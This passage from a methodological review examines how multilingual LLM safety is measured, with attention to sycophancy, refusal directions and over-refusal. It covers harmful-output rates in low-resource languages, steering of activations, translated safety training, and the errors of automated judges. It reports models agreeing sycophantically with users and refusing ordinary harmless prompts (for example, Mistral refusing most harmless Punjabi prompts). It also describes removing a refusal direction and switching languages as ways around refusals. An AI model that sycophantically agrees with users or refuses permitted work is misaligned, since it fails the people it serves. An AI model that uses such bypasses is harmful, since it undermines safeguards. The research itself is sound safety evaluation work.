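That doesn't rule out a larger effect in other languages. Swahili and Javanese had the most requests with large gaps, but no native speaker rated the translations in those languages, so Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic quality scores. In Bengali, where they could check, the correlation between those scores and native speakers' ratings averaged only 0.29.

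### Counting only requests answered safely in English

Testers can also correct the raw rate by using each request's English result as a control. They keep the requests that a model answered safely in English and count how many get an unsafe answer after translation. Because the model declined these requests in English, an unsafe answer suggests that its refusal did not carry over to the other language.

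Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) tested whether requests that models refused in English got unsafe answers in other languages. It covered ten models and 79 languages, and concluded that safety gets worse in low-resource languages. According to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, Welo Data is a division of Welocalize that supplies multilingual data for training AI. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models need more such data, which is a reason to want independent replication.

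Conditioning on English can also change which of two models looks safer. In an invented example, models X and Y receive the same 100 harmful requests. In English, X answers 50 safely and Y answers 90 safely, including the same 50. After translation into another language, X gives harmful answers to 10 of the 50 requests it had answered safely and to 45 of the 50 it had failed. Y gives harmful answers to 27 of the 90 it had answered safely, including 5 of the 50 that X also answered safely, and to 8 of the 10 it had failed.

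| Requests counted | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 55% | 35% |
| Those the same model answered safely in English | 20% (10/50) | 30% (27/90) |
| Those both models answered safely in English | 20% (10/50) | 10% (5/50) |

Y is safer than X on all requests and on the shared set, but looks worse when each model is scored on its own set. X's own set contains only easy requests because X already failed the hard ones in English. The shared set is fairer for ranking models, but it leaves out half of the requests, and adding a third model could change which requests it includes.

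Conditioning on English also makes it impossible to find that English is less safe. It drops every request that got a harmful answer in English, so English has a rate of zero and any other language can only equal it or do worse. For Grok, this would hide that English had the highest harmful-output rate. The measure is useful for finding refusals that are lost in other languages, but it can't test whether a lower rate in a low-resource language is real.

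Chance also produces some apparent losses. If a model gives a harmful answer to an English request one time in ten, the tester will usually see a safe answer first and keep the request, but asking again in English would still give a harmful answer 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18% to 28% of requests switched between refusal and compliance when only the random seed or the level of randomness changed. Testers could measure this effect by repeating the English requests, then subtract it from the apparent loss.

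Even when a model gives no unsafe answers in English, the causes of its unsafe answers in other languages can be hard to separate. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests from HarmBench, so conditioning on English would remove nothing. In five other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. The paper reports that it can't determine how many of these resulted from translation errors, mistakes by the automated judge, thin training data or cultural framing.

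The choice of judge may greatly affect the measured rate. The Bengali rate in that test was 10.7%, while Atil and colleagues found 54% for the same model on a larger set of HarmBench requests. The two tests used different requests, translations and judges, and the judge in the test with the lower rate had only a billion parameters.

### Choosing between two ready-made answers

A third approach avoids failed answers by using answers written in advance instead of having the model generate them. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. For each prompt, they wrote one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, then measured which one the model assigned a higher probability.

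A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. The score of an answer is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

S = (1/N) Σ log P(token)

N is the number of tokens. Without averaging, a longer answer would nearly always score lower than a shorter one, because each extra token lowers the total. If the agreeing answer has the higher score, the prompt counts as sycophantic.

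The researchers tested six open models on 33 topics in 38 languages, with 150 prompts for each topic and language. They grouped the languages into high-resource, low-resource (such as Hindi and Tamil) and "zero-shot" (languages almost absent from fine-tuning data, such as Khmer and Lao). The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing answer.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
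|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models did worst in the zero-shot languages. Sarvam-M, which is built for Indian languages, was slightly less sycophantic in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its training data and to how well its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, handles Indian scripts.

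The method removes the need to write, and the paper argues that this completely separates safety from writing ability. But the model still has to read the prompt and both answers. A model that understood none of them might choose the agreeing answer about half the time, and many of the rates in the table are close to 50%.

If Qwen had the same preferences in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but understood only 32% of the prompts and guessed on the rest, it would choose the agreeing answer 0.32 × 26.3% + 0.68 × 50% ≈ 42% of the time. This is almost exactly the rate in the table. Limited ability pushes this measure up towards 50%, but tends to push a harmful-output rate down towards zero. The same weak model could therefore look unusually safe when judged by its harmful-output rate and unusually unsafe when judged by this measure.

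The results by topic also fit this explanation, since a general difficulty with the language would affect all topics about equally. Qwen's rate was 18.2 points higher in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones on neutral topics such as entertainment, and 19.8 points higher on dangerous ones such as illegal activities. Shah and colleagues take the similar gaps to mean that safety training gives no extra protection on the topics where it matters most.

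The most extreme results are harder to explain by guessing. On dangerous topics, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Either the models lean towards agreement in those languages, or the agreeing answers are easier to predict as text, perhaps because they use more common words. Scoring both answers without the user's prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

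The quality of the translated answers also matters, because even a model inclined to refuse will assign a low probability to an awkwardly translated refusal. Two bilingual volunteers per language checked the translations and agreed with each other 90.2% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure the share of translations they approved.

A forced choice also can't show what the model would write on its own. Both ready-made answers may be very unlikely, so a model that gives the refusal a slightly higher probability might still produce harmful instructions or nonsense when writing freely. Because the method needs token probabilities, Shah and colleagues could test only open models of up to 24 billion parameters, and their results don't extend to the large commercial chatbots.

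## Experiments on the model itself: internal signals and added safety training

The methods above judge a model by what it writes or by which ready-made answer it prefers. With an open model, researchers can also inspect the numbers it computes while reading a request, alter them, and see whether it then refuses. They can train the model further and repeat the test. These experiments help distinguish a model that fails to detect the harm in a request from one that detects it and answers anyway.

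### Reading a harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues used the activations at the last token of each request, because by then the model has read all of it. They averaged the activations over many harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless requests. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the harmfulness direction *v*. A new request with activations *h* gets the harmfulness score

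*s* = *h* · *v*

Multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding the products gives the score. The more the activations resemble those of harmful requests, the higher the score.

To test a language such as Khmer, the researchers computed *v* from requests in ten high-resource languages and used it to score Khmer requests. If harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, the activations still separate the two. The AUC measures how clearly they do so, as the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

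A high AUC doesn't show that a model uses the direction *v*, so the researchers removed *v* from the activations of three open models. When they did this in the middle layers, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost no harmful requests in high-resource languages, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused fewer than 15%. Refusal in these models evidently depends on this direction or something close to it.

### Harmful requests that score too low for a refusal

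These three models refused harmful requests about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and Gemma's fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%. But the direction separated harmful from harmless requests in all six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases.

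Aziz and colleagues attribute this to a downward shift in the scores. Suppose that in English, harmful requests score about 10, harmless ones score about 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 3 and harmless ones about −1, the score still separates them, but the model refuses neither. As expected under this explanation, adding *v* to the activations restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and doing so required more *v* than in high-resource languages.

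The researchers then tried to correct the shift without retraining the models. They trained a simple classifier on activations from high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in each low-resource language. They added *v* to the activations when the classifier labelled a new request harmful and removed *v* when it labelled the request harmless.

On average, the models then refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones in the low-resource languages. Refusal selectivity rose from 34.0 to 54.5 points. AdaSteer, an earlier method that also alters activations, reached only 6.8 points with the same examples because it made the models refuse over half of the harmless requests. The 64 examples in the target language mattered most for Llama, whose selectivity rose from 26.6 to 41.5 points with them but fell to 19.0 without them.

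The paper reports that the correction preserved the models' general ability, as measured by a multilingual knowledge exam. But in the four low-resource languages tested, the models scored 23% to 35% before the correction, and guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. Scores this close to chance can hardly fall, so the exam doesn't show that the correction is harmless in those languages.

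The models still didn't refuse about a third of harmful requests. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled nearly all of these harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of them harmful, but adding *v* didn't produce a refusal. In Amharic, this happened with more than half of all harmful requests sent to Qwen. Perhaps Qwen cannot write a recognisable refusal in Amharic, in which case the judge would count a garbled attempt as no refusal.

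The judge also made mistakes in the other direction. When people checked 600 answers, they disagreed with it on 45, and in 32 of those it had counted a refusal where they saw none. The true refusal rates are therefore probably a little lower than the published ones.

Before the correction, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones. If a test found a low harmful-output rate for this model in Amharic, refusals could explain almost none of it.

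### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that these results depend on easy comparisons. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A model could distinguish these from requests about weapons by vocabulary alone. Even classifying requests only by length gave an AUC of 0.688 on a similar set.

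They tested this by training a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applying it to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless requests came from Alpaca. In the hard version, all requests came from XSTest, whose harmless requests use alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about closing a frozen computer program. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in six of the languages.

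| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The easy version reproduces the earlier result, with high AUCs even in Amharic. In the hard version, the classifier still works almost perfectly in English and French, but it loses much of its accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and does little better than guessing in Amharic.

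Poor translation could also explain the drop, since a small translation model produced all the requests. The researchers translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But the check measures overlap across the whole sentence, so it could miss a single mistranslated word that changes the right answer to a hard request.

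Tokenization may also play a part. Qwen's tokenizer splits Telugu text into about eight tokens per English word, compared with about one for Mandarin. After Balani and Panda accounted for this fragmentation and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nine languages are too few to say which factor matters most.

The two versions also differ in their harmful requests, so some of the drop may come from harm that is harder to spot. The paper also calls the 200 harmful XSTest requests "safe", presumably by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Despite these problems, the comparison shows a gap in the earlier evidence. Aziz and colleagues also tried their classifier on harmful requests from MultiJail and an Indonesian test set, but they kept the easy harmless requests. Their 54.5-point selectivity has the same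 limitation, because a corrected model might still refuse many harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the size of the signal instead of its accuracy. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, from the English collection Do-Not-Answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations and wrote versions with local wording.

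The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless English requests, much as Aziz and colleagues did. They then asked how much of the English gap between the two remains in each language:

retained signal = 100 × (*H*ₗ − *N*ₗ) / (*H*ₑ − *N*ₑ)

*H* is the average score of harmful requests along the English direction, and *N* is the average score of harmless ones; l marks the other language and e marks English. With the invented numbers for Khmer above, the retained signal would be 100 × (3 − (−1)) / (10 − 0), or 40%.

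The main results cover three models in four languages, and 11 of the 12 combinations retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Half of the combinations had negative values for the literal translations, which means harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Local wording made little difference to the results.

Native speakers also read the models' answers. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Qwen 2.5's Amharic answers often contained corrupted script. Neither model retained much of the English signal in these languages, but the missing refusal led to a harmful answer from Mistral and failed answers from Qwen.

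The study has no comparison language in which the models refuse reliably, so it is hard to judge how low 10% is. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable language exists for models of this size. But in Aziz and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 82.5% of harmful requests in Arabic, so Arabic could have shown how much signal usually accompanies reliable refusals. Oppong and colleagues also didn't alter the activations, so their evidence is a correlation. They acknowledge that the way tokenizers split Amharic words may distort the results.

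### Can all three results be true?

A small signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests scored 10 in English and 1 in Hausa, and harmless ones scored 0 in both, Hausa would retain 10% of the signal. The AUC in Hausa would still be close to 1 if the scores in each group varied by only a few tenths. A small signal would also explain why the models so rarely refuse. *Minionese*, a test set covering 18 languages, similarly reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages register too weakly on the refusal directions, which leaves the refusal mechanism "intact but untriggered".

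The negative values are harder to reconcile. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues report −7.4%, which means the average harmful request scored below the average harmless one. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for every low-resource language in their Llama model, which would normally require harmful requests to score higher on average. The two studies used different requests and layers, and one computed its direction from English while the other used ten languages. At least one of the two findings must therefore depend on these choices, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

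The hard comparisons suggest that the weaker signal may consist of recognising a few alarming words in Amharic without understanding enough of the sentence. A model could then separate bomb-making from cookery, but not a dangerous question from an innocent one that uses the same words. If so, Aziz and colleagues are right that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. The claim in their title, that these are "not representation failures", goes further than their evidence.

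The success of adding *v* in low-resource languages shows that the models can still produce refusals there. It doesn't show that they recognise which requests they should refuse, because earlier work in English found that adding *v* makes models refuse harmless requests too.

### Safety training on translated examples

Another way to find the cause is to train a model on safety examples in a low-resource language and see whether refusals improve. Shen and colleagues did this in an early experiment with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. They translated a set of English safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They then trained the model on these examples, either by supervised fine-tuning alone or by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and compared the results with Meta's chat version.

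As in their GPT-4 test, the harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that are harmful. The last column converts this to a share of all answers, but only roughly, because the calculation combines averages. Each cell gives the percentage for high-resource languages first, then for low-resource ones.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, of relevant answers | Relevant answers | Harmful, of all answers |
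|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4 / 80.4 | 33.0 / 24.8 | 26 / 20 |
| Fine-tuned on translations | 57.4 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 28.2 | 22 / 20 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 66.0 / 78.0 | 33.8 / 23.6 | 22 / 18 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 / 57.0 | 90.8 / 36.8 | 32 / 21 |

Among relevant answers, the base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap appeared only with safety training. Meta's training lowered the harmful rate by about 42 points in high-resource languages and 23 in low-resource ones. (The paper's text gives these reductions as 45% and about 20%.) Fine-tuning on translated examples lowered it by 20 and 10 points, respectively. Adding reinforcement learning undid part of this gain and left the low-resource rate only 2.4 points below the base model's.

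In low-resource languages, the scoring model used in reinforcement learning scored the safe answer above the harmful one only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in pretraining, because a model pretrained on little Hausa text can't learn much from safety examples in Hausa.

When harmful answers are measured as a share of all answers, low-resource languages look safer in every row of the table, including the one for Meta's chat version. In high-resource languages, that version refused far more often than the base model, but it also understood and followed many more requests, so the estimated share of harmful answers rose from 26% to 32%. In low-resource languages, most of its answers were still irrelevant, which kept the harmful share near 20%.

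The overall rates of harmful answers in the table may not hold in other tests. Deng and colleagues used different requests and found that a chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only about 2% of them. Comparisons within the table are therefore more informative than any single figure in it.

### Transferring refusals from English

Later researchers have had more success with models that can already refuse in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* first disabled refusal in two safety-trained models, then retrained them with direct preference optimisation. Training on English examples alone cut the average harmful-output rate in low-resource languages from 59.0% to 3.3% in one model and from 68.7% to 9.1% in the other. Adding examples in the other eleven languages lowered the second model's rate to 0.8%, but left the first model's rate slightly higher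 than English-only training did, at 6.0%.

This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, but they started with a base model that had never learned to refuse. The models here had learned to refuse and then lost that ability, so retraining may have restored what remained of it. The languages also matter, since a method that works in a smaller European language may fail in Hausa or Kamba.

A model's refusals carry over better to some low-resource languages than to others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may explain why the model complied much less often in it than in the other three low-resource languages.

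*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes a way to transfer refusals from English to another language without writing any example answers. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both languages, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the other language. The student receives only the request in the other language. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, and tends to give extra weight to the tokens that matter most to a refusal.

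The researchers trained the models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them on MultiJail in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of all requests whose answers failed before and after training, for the version of the method in which the teacher writes the training answers. An answer failed if it was unsafe or invalid, so these percentages are not harmful-output rates.

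| Language | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali (in the training data) | 14.0 → 0.6 | 22.2 → 4.8 |
| Javanese (not in the training data) | 39.4 → 11.1 | 19.7 → 17.5 |
| Swahili (not in the training data) | 69.5 → 6.0 | 94.9 → 63.8 |

Llama improved greatly in Swahili even though the training contained no Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals in the same four languages lowered its Swahili rate only to 50.8% and cut its average score on a multilingual knowledge exam from 48% to 18%. With self-distillation, the exam score stayed at about 47%. Exam questions seldom sound dangerous, though, so the exam is a weak check for over-refusal.

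In Swahili, 57.1% of Qwen's answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The researchers looked at its reasoning and found that Qwen assessed the requests safely in English, then failed to write a valid Swahili answer. A harmful-output rate that counted invalid answers as safe would be 6.7% for Qwen and at most 6.0% for Llama, which would make the models look almost equally safe. But Llama gave safe, valid answers to 94% of the requests, compared with only 36% for Qwen.

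Qwen's trouble also shows that failed answers don't always mask weak safeguards. The model identified the harm and lacked only the ability to say so in Swahili. A comprehension probe in English would show that it understood the requests, but a count of refusals in Swahili would miss most of its attempts to decline.

The automated judge could have mislabelled some of these answers. Five people checked a sample of 1,956 and agreed with the judge more than 97% of the time, but they read English machine translations, so they couldn't assess the original Swahili or Javanese.

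More text in the weaker languages may make the transfer more reliable. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains only the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour between languages, and reports that adding text in languages outside the high-resource group stabilised the effect. This fits Shen and colleagues' view that safety training works better once a model has some command of the language. The models refused about as often as before on tests of over-refusal.

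### Raising ability and measuring harm again

If a model gives few harmful answers in a language because it knows the language poorly, it should give more once its command of the language improves. The most direct test would be to improve that command without changing the model's safety training, then count harmful answers again. Few studies seem to have tried this, and those that come close also changed other things.

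*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) has part of the design such a test would need. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for safety in Hausa and tested five configurations on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa requests. An automated judge rated the answers' safety and the quality of their Hausa separately, which makes it possible to check whether the two change together. They chose this model partly because it handles low-resource languages comparatively well for its size, so that they could attribute failures to its safety training and not to weak language skills. But because their fine-tuning targeted safety, the experiment can't show how better Hausa alone would affect safety.

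Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on text in many languages. They gave ALMA and the original the same safety training. In low-resource languages, 29.8% of ALMA's answers were relevant, against 28.2% of the original's, and 68.2% of ALMA's relevant answers were harmful, against 70.6% of the original's. Multiplying the two rates gives a harmful share of about 20% of all answers for both models. The extra pretraining had barely improved the model's ability to follow requests, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal much.

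*BYOL* (2026) adapts models to low-resource languages and then merges them with the original model. Merging helps preserve the behaviour on bias and toxicity that the original learned in English, but the paper warns that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. It calls for test sets that cover harmful requests separately from bias and toxicity.

A rise in harmful output after language training wouldn't prove that limited ability had been protecting users, because fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless examples in nine languages. In some settings, the models then complied with adversarial requests four times as often, and these changes didn't track changes in general ability. An experiment would therefore need a control, such as the same amount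 of harmless training in a language the model already knows well.

Comparisons between existing models offer some indirect evidence. The six open models that Nawal and colleagues tested tended to give more harmful answers after fetching a page in languages they understood better (*r* = 0.42). Among the closed models, better comprehension was associated with fewer harmful answers (*r* = −0.39), though this could be chance (*p* = 0.083).

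*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found a similar split between two languages. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares many words with English, models that understood more had a strong tendency to give fewer harmful answers (*r* = −0.76). In Yoruba, which most of the models understood badly, those that understood more had a slight tendency to give more harmful answers (*r* = 0.25). Harmful answers may therefore become more common as a model begins to understand a language, then less common once it understands enough to recognise what it should refuse. To test this, researchers would have to measure one model's comprehension, refusals and harmful answers at several stages of its language training.

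## Tests written and judged by speakers of the language

Most of the tests described so far translate English requests and use an automated judge to score the answers. Either step can lower the harmful-output rate in a language even if the model refuses no more often, because translation may make a harmful request harmless and the judge may miss a harmful answer. Speakers of the language can catch both errors and can also tell whether an answer would have been useful to the person who asked.

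### Requests based on local harms

A fluent translation can change the meaning of a request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt about forging someone's handwriting whose Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", which sounds innocent. The law also varies by place. One prompt was meant to get models to violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewer of the Cantonese answers, who worked in Canada, pointed out that the copyright had expired there.

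*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) starts from harms that matter in South Asia, such as claims of caste superiority, religious provocation and false cures. Researchers with expertise in the region wrote 500 prompts in English. Native speakers then translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali, with instructions to preserve the intent rather than the literal wording. Reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28, or about 4% of those checked. A quarter of the prompts are harmless questions, such as one about the capital of Kerala, so the test can also measure over-refusal.

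*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write requests and people to check them. xAI's Grok 3 produced scenarios set in particular African countries, then wrote two harmful and two harmless requests for each. The researchers chose Grok 3 partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers from each country labelled every request as safe or unsafe, and annotators reviewed the machine translations into ten African languages.

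*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) uses 2,951 prompts written in Albanian rather than translated. They average under nine tokens and resemble the short questions people type into a chatbot. The prompts use only Standard Albanian, although harmful slang often appears in regional dialects and informal speech, so Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the set may underestimate the risk to many Albanian speakers.

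Local wording doesn't always change the result. In LoDNA, it made little difference to the models' internal signals.

### The same prompts in twelve languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent their prompts to ten models, ranging from Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 to older open models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the 60,000 answers safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The 18.7% is not a harmful-output rate, because "unsafe" included factual errors and some of the prompts were harmless.

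For a given model, all 12 language versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that identical prompts get different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This makes the inconsistency sound worse than it is, because a single different label among the 12 breaks the agreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). The models' consistency scores in the paper range from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. These scores are too high to measure agreement across all 12 languages, and may show how often a language matched the most common label.

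Some of the inconsistency may come from the test itself. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut off every answer at 200 tokens, and many tokenizers split Indian scripts into small pieces. Balani and Panda found that Telugu text took eight tokens per equivalent English word in a Qwen model. At that rate, 200 tokens hold the equivalent of about 25 English words. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's examples include a Kannada answer that the judge labelled ambiguous because it was incomplete. They checked tokenization and found no unknown tokens and an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word, but they used two tokenizers that don't belong to the models they tested.

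The share of safe answers also varied by language. The abstract gives the spread as over 17%, but the figures for individual models range from 4.0% for Qwen1.5-7B to 14% for Cohere's Command A. The judge labelled only 4.6% of Qwen's answers safe, so its small spread doesn't indicate equal protection. Models tended to give more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, so fewer safe answers in those three languages don't mean an equal rise in harmful ones. None of the 60,000 answers were to the English prompts, so the results can't show whether models are safer in any of these languages than in English.

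The direction of such results is easy to misread. In the paper's opening example, models were asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. Their answers were labeled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this to mean that users can get around safety controls by switching languages. But the labels describe the answers, so they suggest that the models were safer in Odia than in Hindi. The Odia answers may have been better, they may have been too vague to be harmful, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the harm in them.

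### When over-refusal looks like safety

Some models refused a large share of the harmless prompts in certain languages. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% in Hindi, which has far more digital text than Punjabi or Odia, so over-refusal doesn't depend only on a language's resource level. These are the worst cases. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini refused the fewest harmless prompts.

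Over-refusal can make a language look safe because a model that refuses indiscriminately also refuses harmful requests. If Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of Punjabi prompts regardless of whether they were harmful, at most 38.4% of the harmful ones could get a harmful answer. This would lower its harmful-output rate even though its refusal selectivity would be zero.

Some of Mistral's refusals may also have been language deflections. The judge's "refusal" label covered any clear refusal to engage with a prompt, so an apology for not speaking Punjabi would probably have counted as one.

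A model can misunderstand a prompt even when its refusal mentions the right kind of harm. Vij and colleagues describe a Telugu prompt that asked about a Japanese student's ethnicity. The model misread the student's name as part of a school's name, "Bank High School", and declined because it had no access to private information about individuals. A judge would reasonably count this as a refusal on privacy grounds, although the model had not understood whom the question was about.

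### A joint test by government institutes

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test that Vij and colleagues report, with government institutes and offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Some prompts were harmless, and the others covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions.

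The partners tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and published the results without identifying which model produced which results. An automated judge labelled every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and as a refusal or not. People who knew the language then reviewed the labels, and their decision overrode the judge's when they disagreed.

Reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. The Frontier Model Forum cites the exercise as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

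Reviewers were supposed to accept an answer only if it was both safe and relevant, but they didn't always apply the relevance condition, so these figures should be read with care. The French team found answers that passed only because the model had failed to understand the instruction. The Telugu reviewer reports that many answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt, and that others were so hard to read that they "can be marked safe". The Telugu acceptance rate therefore includes some failed answers.

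The Telugu reviewer was also surprised that the models so rarely said they didn't understand the language, and argued that saying so would have been the most appropriate answer to most of the prompts. Language deflection doesn't count as a helpful answer, but it at least lets people know to look for help elsewhere.

The tests predate February 2025 and used models that their developers have since replaced. Most languages had one test run and very few reviewers, so small differences between languages may not be real.

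### Harmful answers that judges miss

The partners also measured how often their automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Swahili, it was 5% or less. An automated judge can therefore be unreliable even in a language with plenty of training text. The true disagreement may be greater, because reviewers could see the judge's label before choosing their own.

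The Japanese team published the full comparison for 400 answers from each model. None of those answers responded to prompts from the set designed to trick the models.

| Label | Model 1, judge | Model 1, people | Model 2, judge | Model 2, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 | 11 | 30 |
| Refusal | 67 | 152 | 150 | 224 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 292 | 167 | 239 | 146 |

The judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 19 of the 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. These errors lowered the first model's measured rate of unacceptable answers from 20.3% to 10.3%. If a judge misses half the harmful answers in one language and none in another, the first language will appear to have half the harmful-output rate of the second even when the true rates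 are equal.

The judge also missed more than half of the first model's refusals. It labeled most of these, along with the unacceptable answers it had missed, as neither harmful nor refusals. An auditor who relied on these labels could mistake everything in that group for evasive or failed answers and underestimate both the harm and the refusals.

Vij and colleagues found that the judge made mistakes most often when an answer opened with a warning but still gave harmful help. In response to one Telugu prompt about a deceptive advertisement, a model listed the steps in English and added a short section on ethics, which led the judge to accept the answer. Both models had refused the same request in English.

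Manners also affect which refusals a judge detects. In Farsi, where a blunt refusal can seem impolite, models often explained first and declined later, or only suggested a legal alternative. The judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer.

For *IndicSafe*, 18 bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report agreement with GPT-4o as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

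κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

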